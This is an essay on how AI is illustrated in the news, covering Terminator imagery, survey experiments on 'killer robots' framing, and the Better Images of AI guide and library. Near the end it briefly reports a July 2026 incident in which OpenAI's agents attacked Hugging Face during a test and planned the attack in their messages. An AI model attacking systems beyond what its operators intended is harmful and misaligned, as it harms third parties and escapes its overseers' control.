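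The researchers whom the BBC interviewed in 2019 expected misplaced fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a different mistake in his 2007 essay on generalizing from fictional evidence. People who know that a film is fiction may still start from it when they think about the future, and then adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the standard experiments, people who have just seen an arbitrary number give estimates too close to it. In the same way, a reader who laughs at the time travel in *The Terminator* might still ask who would win a war against the machines without asking why there would be a war.

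These predictions need to be measured differently. If Sandberg is right, a Terminator picture should make a warning about AI less persuasive. If the picture spreads fear, it should reduce support for AI. If it acts as an anchor, it should shape people's ideas of what an AI catastrophe would look like, and it could affect both frightened and scornful readers this way.

### "Killer robots" and science-fiction films

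Carpenter tested the effect of wording before anyone tested the effect of pictures. In a 2013 YouGov survey, described on Duck of Minerva, she asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines choose targets. Half of them read dry military language about weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question, about support for a campaign to ban such weapons, used either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference to the answers, and any difference was within the survey's margin of error. But with 500 people in each half, a shift of up to about six percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

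A reader objected in the comments that a comic-book label might lead people to belittle a serious issue. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way. That is mild evidence against both Sandberg's view and the fear of a panic. But if the label amused about as many people as it alarmed, the totals would barely change.

Kevin Young and Carpenter studied the films themselves in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they summarised on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the "killer robots"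 label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. (The label result may come from the same survey as Carpenter's earlier one, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.)

The exception was people who had seen a great deal of science fiction. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and more opposed still if they were asked about films first. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong but give no figure in their summary. Nobody assigned these people to watch science fiction, so something else about them could explain their opposition. In other American surveys, heavier viewers of science fiction have been more favourable to AI. The effect of asking about films first is better evidence, because the question order was assigned at random, but it applies to a small group.

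When Young and Carpenter looked at the reasons people gave in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most described moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. Opinions were also fairly settled, with nearly 40% of Carpenter's sample strongly opposed to the weapons, which may have left little for a label to change. People know less about superintelligence, and the android illustrates it much less accurately than it does an autonomous weapon, so the results on killer robots may not apply to it.

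In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief who befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who says he is building a time machine, and has no robots in it. Afterwards the students rated, from 1 to 5, how clear an idea they had of robots that care for the elderly and how willing they would be to use one. Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* rated their idea of such robots one point clearer, and the difference was still there two weeks later. Their willingness to use one was only 0.16 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce in so small a group.

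The researchers also found a statistical path from the film to a clearer idea of such robots, then to a sense that the robots fitted the students' own values, and then to greater willingness. Only the film was randomly assigned, however, so the later links are correlations. The robot was also kind, and a grimmer film might well have had a different effect. The result about clarity carries over to the Terminator. A work of fiction left students feeling that they understood a technology most of them had never encountered. This is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, although Appel and colleagues measured how clear the idea felt, not how accurate it was.

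### Experiments on coverage and pictures

Two experiments at the University of Delaware more closely resembled reading a newspaper. In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave students versions of a news article that presented AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box, as both, or as neither. The students' opinions of AI hardly differed between versions. The only clear effect was that the article with both views produced stronger positive emotions. Yet when the students wrote about AI in their own words, they repeatedly mentioned threatening computers and killer robots from films. They seem to have had these images in mind already, which makes it harder for any one article to change their opinions much.

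Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of such pictures in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read the same short definition of AI. The researchers assigned people at random to also read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives, a sentence saying that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences, or neither. Each person then saw one of three sets of pictures or none, also at random. The sets showed Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two real household robots, or menacing film AIs (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film). The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers about developing, funding and banning it.

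The pictures made no significant difference on their own and accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in people's answers. Roughly 500 people saw each set, so the experiment would probably have detected an average shift of a fifth of a point. This is good evidence against the idea that seeing a picture of the Terminator turns people against AI regardless of what they are reading.

The combination of text and picture had a slight effect on support. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning and saw the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw the voice assistants. These two groups read opposite sentences as well as seeing different pictures, so the half-point gap can't be attributed to the picture alone. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of this size.

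The people who read only the warning offer a more informative comparison. Their support averaged 2.41 across all the picture conditions and 2.22 with the film villains, so it must have averaged about 2.5 with the other pictures or none. People who read neither sentence also averaged 2.50. So the warning seems to have lowered support only when it appeared with the Terminator. Sandberg's heuristic predicts instead that the picture would weaken the warning by making it look silly.

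This evidence is too weak to show that Sandberg was wrong. Bingaman and colleagues did not set out to test this comparison, which rests on about 140 people who saw the villains with the warning. The researchers measured support for AI, and a person can oppose a technology without believing that it might kill everybody. Respondents answered immediately, whereas Sandberg was describing a reputation that builds up over years of coverage. The pictures accompanied a definition of AI in a survey, so people had no headline to click on and no article to skip. Obozintsev used articles but varied the words, so neither experiment isolated the effect of a Terminator picture on a reader of a news story about AI.

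### What people picture when they think of AI

Interviews are better suited than ratings to studying anchoring, which is about what people imagine. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 Budapest university students from outside science and engineering, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one involving AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

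Many students thought first of *The Terminator* when they imagined a bad future. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without being prompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Some had never watched the films they mentioned. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The good futures were vaguer, and tended to include today's conveniences and robots that do the housework.

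Few students took the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others believed that the films exaggerated a real problem, so they expected a milder version of it, 100 or 200 years from now. One student decided on reflection that things would not happen as they do in *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but those films were still the first image that came to her mind at the start of the interview.

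This looks much like the process Yudkowsky described, in which people start from the film and then adjust. To show that people adjust too little, Vicsek and Pinter would have needed either a comparison group with no knowledge of the films, which would be hard to find, or a correct answer to compare the students' answers with. They also mentioned robots in their question about the bad future, which encourages people to think of films about robots. And if skluug is right that the real danger is worse than *The Terminator*, students who toned the film down at all were moving away from the truth.

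The interviews also give Sandberg some support. A danger two centuries away is easy to ignore, even for someone who accepts that it is real. Vicsek and Pinter suggest, as an untested implication of their findings, that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble science-fiction plots. A few students had also reacted against the gloom of the films by becoming more hopeful about AI, which would be surprising if the films simply spread fear.

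By the second round of interviews, many of the students had used ChatGPT or similar programs. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought the films seemed less far-fetched now that a machine could hold a conversation, while others thought that using the programs had shown how much the films exaggerated.

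## Attempts to change the pictures

Some researchers have set conditions on the choice of picture before agreeing to speak to the press. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, told Danny Fortson of The Times of London that he would not give an interview "until you agree not to put a Terminator on it". Fortson ended the article by admitting that the newspaper had recently run a picture of a Terminator robot with its review of Russell's book. Russell could set a condition on the interview because Fortson needed his cooperation, but the newspaper could review the book without it.

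Fortson found Russell's rule "a tad ironic", because in 2017 Russell had released *Slaughterbots* with the Future of Life Institute. In this short film, swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and explode in their faces. But the rule and the film are consistent. Russell is willing to frighten people about autonomous weapons, which he says are possible today. Nadibaidze (2024) reports in *Visuals of AI in the military domain* that Russell objects to Terminator references because they make such weapons seem like a matter for the future. According to Russell, the Swiss defence department built a drone like those in the film after seeing it, just to find out whether it could.

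Teemu Roos, a professor of computer science in Helsinki, says in the University of Helsinki's *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the wrong story* that he warns journalists not to use Terminator images if they want to interview him again. He reports that the journalists who interview him have found better pictures. He is mostly concerned that politicians who regard AI as futuristic will write poor laws for a technology that has been changing society for at least ten years. He also worries that the images put off people who dislike science fiction, such as his wife, a doctor who changes the channel whenever it comes on. He would like doctors to take an interest in AI. He suggests that editors treat AI like economic news, which is just as abstract but which they often illustrate with pictures of the people it affects.

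### Written advice

Daniel Leufer, a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, offered editors a simpler rule on AI Myths, a website he created about misconceptions of AI. Its page *AI = shiny humanoid robots* advises never illustrating an article with a humanoid robot unless the article is explicitly about humanoid robots. The rule covers friendly robots as well as armed ones. One of the site's examples is an article about AI for small businesses illustrated with R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, a robot that is fine in itself but has nothing to do with the subject. For articles that are about robots, the site recommends a database of photographs of existing ones.

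An editor can apply this rule in seconds, and it excludes every Terminator picture from a story about software. A safety researcher could accept the rule without sharing the site's view of the risk. Mozilla's *Debunking 8 harmful myths about AI* lists superintelligence among the misconceptions that Leufer set out to dismantle. The project is no longer active, and the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AI Myths* (2022, updated July 2026) describes it as "put to rest".

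In *AI Coverage Best Practices, According to AI Researchers*, a list for reporters published by the website Skynet Today, Kurenkov blamed tabloids for the worst inaccuracies and praised specialist reporters at The New York Times and Wired. He warned that even responsible outlets can spread misconceptions through their wording, images and analogies. An article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network usefully suggests that whenever journalists write "AI", they stop and consider whether "algorithm", "automation" or "computer program" would fit instead. The article doesn't extend this exercise to pictures, but an editor who has replaced "AI" with "computer program" will find it harder to justify illustrating the story with a metal skeleton.

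All this advice is better at ruling pictures out than at supplying new ones, and an editor on deadline still has to publish something.

### The Better Images of AI library

The Better Images of AI project began supplying alternatives on 14 December 2021. Gary Price (2021) reproduced the launch announcement in *New Resource*. We and AI, an organisation founded by Tania Duarte, coordinates the project. The BBC's research department contributed research, images and a website, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge was the academic partner. Founding supporters included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The first few images dealt with subjects such as computer vision and the "click workers" who label the data AI systems learn from.

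Artists donated most of the early images or made them on commission. The UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council funded research in 2022 into what users of such images needed. More money for artists came through the BBC and AI4Media, a European research consortium. AI4Media commissioned three artists and held an open call, which together produced 14 images. The team told its artists which subjects the library lacked and which clichés to avoid. It also accepted several pictures from a July 2023 workshop where more than 50 people, most of them not professional artists, made images of AI.

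Anyone can use the pictures in the Better Images of AI library for free if they give the credit required by the Creative Commons licence on each image's card. UKRI's public record of the research grant, *Better Images of AI*, lists 26 images at the time of the 2022 workshops, growing to 36 during the research project. It also records 30 more added in November 2023, which makes at least 66 by the end of that year. The library has kept growing but is still tiny beside commercial stock libraries, which offer millions of pictures.

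Maggie Mustaklem, the Oxford researcher who described what the stock libraries offer, told the Reuters Institute that the project was doing "incredible work", but that none of its graphics had suited a healthcare client of hers. She thought the problem was too big for one small organisation, and that publishers should plan pictures together with the research and writing. The project had already acknowledged in 2023 that it had no funding to meet the demand for images and advice. More money would help with the shortage of medical pictures, but it would not make newsrooms plan pictures any earlier.

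### The 2023 guide

Dihal and Duarte (2023), in *Better Images of AI*, turned the 2022 research into a short guide for people who choose or make pictures. They list eight things to avoid:

- the colour blue
- descending computer code
- the human brain
- references to science fiction
- white robots
- white men in suits
- AI that looks human
- versions of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* with a robot's hand

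*The Terminator* comes under science fiction, along with *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Minority Report*. Dihal and Duarte object separately to pictures of androids with guns, which they think spread fear of AI in general and mislead people about what autonomous weapons look like.

Besides objecting to frightening pictures, they argue that blue, which people in richer countries have associated with progress since the nineteenth century, nudges viewers towards acceptance and resignation. Vrabič Dežman (2025), in *Images of AI*, calls this style the "deep blue sublime". An editor who follows the guide's reasoning could therefore reject pictures for being too soothing as well as too alarming.

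Dihal and Duarte propose four criteria for a better image. The first is honesty, which means showing only what the technology can do. A humanoid robot with a stethoscope fails, because medical AI doesn't look like that. The second is humanity, which means showing people who build, train or use AI instead of AI that resembles a person. The third is necessity, which means considering whether the story needs a picture of AI at all. A picture of a farm, for example, might suit a report on AI in farming better. The last is specificity, which means choosing an image that fits the particular technology, use or effect in the story.

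The team drew these criteria from four roundtables and four workshops with more than 100 people, including journalists, artists, academics, company founders and communications staff. This was a sensible way to learn what people who use pictures want and why they choose the ones they do. It could not establish whether the recommended pictures leave readers better informed, because nobody tested what readers understood after seeing them. The guide's claims about harm to public understanding rest on earlier research, which found that many people confuse AI with robotics or with the androids of science fiction but doesn't show how much of that confusion came from the pictures.

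### Archive pictures and military AI

The guide led to a do-it-yourself manual, the 38-page *Archival Images of AI Playbook*, which the design community AIxDESIGN and the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision produced with advice from Better Images of AI (Smith, 2025, *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI*). *Archival Images of AI*, by the playbook's makers Flynn, Piet and colleagues (2024), explains nine techniques, some needing only PowerPoint, for turning old, copyright-free pictures into new ones. To illustrate computer vision, for example, one artist put a scene from a children's book beside emoji of what an algorithm might find in it, including 17 rabbits, 10 flowers and 8 frogs.

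Flynn and colleagues also publish a list of subjects that need pictures, including hidden labour, surveillance, deepfakes and the ecological impact of AI. The list omits loss of control but includes "frontier models", a term safety researchers use for the most capable systems. The artist who took up that subject treated the frontier as the American West, drawing neon boxes on an 1868 print of settlers and a railway to compare the AI industry with colonisation. The picture closest to a safety researcher's worries is for the "black box" brief. It shows naval officers fitting a helmet on a deep-sea diver who has a fragment of an abstract painting in place of a face. Without using a robot, it suggests that nobody knows what is inside a system that people are about to put to work.

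Criticism of the AI industry is also the theme of a later set of collages inspired by the project. Lupton (2026) made them to draw attention to what she calls the "exploitative and extractive ethos" of the big AI companies.

Nadibaidze, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, applied the guide to military AI. She found pictures of humanoid soldiers marching in formation and pressing nuclear buttons. Some outlets printed such pictures with a caption admitting that killer robots do not look like this. Diplomats arriving at an April 2024 conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons also passed a cut-out of a metallic robot at the entrance. More realistic photographs can mislead too. Publishers often use free pictures from the US Department of Defense, including ones of the MQ-9 Reaper drone, which is not an autonomous weapon.

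She recommends showing the people behind these systems and the soldiers and civilians they may affect, and gives photographs of destroyed civilian buildings as an example. Pictures of military AI can more easily be both accurate and alarming than pictures of superintelligence, because armed forces already use AI and photographers can record the damage from a war.

### Evidence of uptake

LSE's *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022), an article by members of the project's network, lists aims such as commissioning better images and stimulating debate, and adds that people are using the images around the world. The grant record names Time, The Independent and The Washington Post as regular users, and Deutsche Welle and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as users of the newer images. Mustaklem said that The Guardian sometimes seemed to use them too.

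A Google News search for "better images of AI" returned 261,000 results in March 2024, the largest figure in the record. The search is a reasonable way to find uses of the library's images, because the licence requires a credit, which normally includes the project's name. But Google's totals are rough estimates, and one article can appear on many sites. The team says every result displays an image from the library, which is wrong if even one result is an article about the project with a different picture. The figure suggests wide use, but it doesn't measure the number of articles or downloads.

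Some smaller examples are better evidence of a changed decision. After the guide appeared, the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism from Washington, replaced a humanlike picture of AI. The news producer Joe Amditis redesigned an ebook about ChatGPT. *How to depict artificial intelligence?*, a page from Wageningen University in the Netherlands, repeats the four criteria. The record also includes the House of Lords, where a communications staff member who had made an animation for an inquiry into autonomous weapons said afterwards that the guide would have been very helpful. The team took this as a strong sign that she would act differently next time, which overstates what her comment shows.

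This evidence doesn't show how often the library's pictures replaced a Terminator. According to the grant record, outlets used them "instead of the standard white plastic androids and Terminators", but the record gives no count of the android and Terminator pictures the same outlets printed before or since. The decline of robot pictures in the German press can't be attributed to the project either, because ChatGPT arrived in the same period. *The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to sort news pictures into ten groups by appearance. Researchers could make a proper comparison by applying the same method to pictures from one set of outlets before and after December 2021.

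Duarte told Wodecki in *AI's image problem* that some larger outlets had "really got the memo" and were commissioning good pictures of their own, which a search for the library's name would miss. She said small publishers and YouTube channels were getting worse, because image generators let people who can't draw produce as many pictures of robots as they like. If she is right about both, the number of bad pictures could be rising even as some larger outlets improve.

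### A picture for the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, is a good story for trying out the guide because it is about both present technology and a loss of control. The candidate image from the library is *Power/Profit* by the artist Clarote, a crowded, brightly coloured illustration of men in suits around a table, a person in a data centre, workers on a production line, and big hands controlling the scenes.

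| Picture | Honesty | Humanity | Necessity | Specificity | Score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminator still | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (2) | No (0) | 2 |
| Blue glowing brain | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (2) | No (0) | 2 |
| Photograph of a data centre | Partly (1) | No (0) | Yes (2) | Partly (1) | 4 |
| *Power/Profit* | Partly (1) | Yes (2) | Yes (2) | No (0) | 5 |

Every picture meets the necessity criterion because the story is about AI. The Terminator still fails the other three criteria, since the agents had no bodies and were not hunting anyone. The brain fails too, although one of the guide's reasons for rejecting brains, that AI systems are "highly specialised", is no longer true of the leading models. The data centre picture accurately shows where such agents run, but it would also suit a story about electricity prices. Adding a technician would raise its humanity score and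 could bring it level with *Power/Profit* or ahead, so the one-point gap between the two pictures means little.

The Terminator still and the blue brain tie at the bottom of the table because none of the criteria covers whether the viewer can tell that something went wrong. A reader who glanced at the still would at least gather that an AI had attacked somebody, whereas the blue brain conveys nothing about the event. *Power/Profit* has the opposite fault to the still. Its big controlling hands are a fair reminder that people built these agents and set the test, but the news was that the agents had done something those people did not intend.

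A better choice would be a photograph of an investigator at a screen, with a few lines of the agents' messages legible. It would meet all four criteria and also warn readers, because the messages show the agents planning the attack. For an incident that has already happened, one picture can therefore satisfy both the project and the safety researchers.

A story about superintelligence is harder to illustrate, since there is nothing yet to photograph. Dihal and Duarte define honesty as not extrapolating "into an unlikely future", so whether a picture of a future AI is honest depends on what one thinks is likely. They call fears of imminent superintelligence unrealistic and fears of AI overthrowing people misplaced, and argue that such fears overshadow the harm AI is already doing. A researcher who expects superintelligence within a few years could apply the same criterion and conclude that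 pictures of chatbots and data labellers are the misleading ones, because they make the danger look smaller than it is.

Even an editor who agreed with that researcher would have trouble finding a picture, because indifference is hard to depict. The examples that safety researchers use might help. Russell, for instance, makes the same comparison with gorillas that Huw Price made in 2012. A photograph of a gorilla at the edge of a cleared forest shows no robot or malice, and nobody would mistake it for a prediction of what the machines will look like. But it would fail the guide's test of specificity and need a caption to explain its connection to AI.
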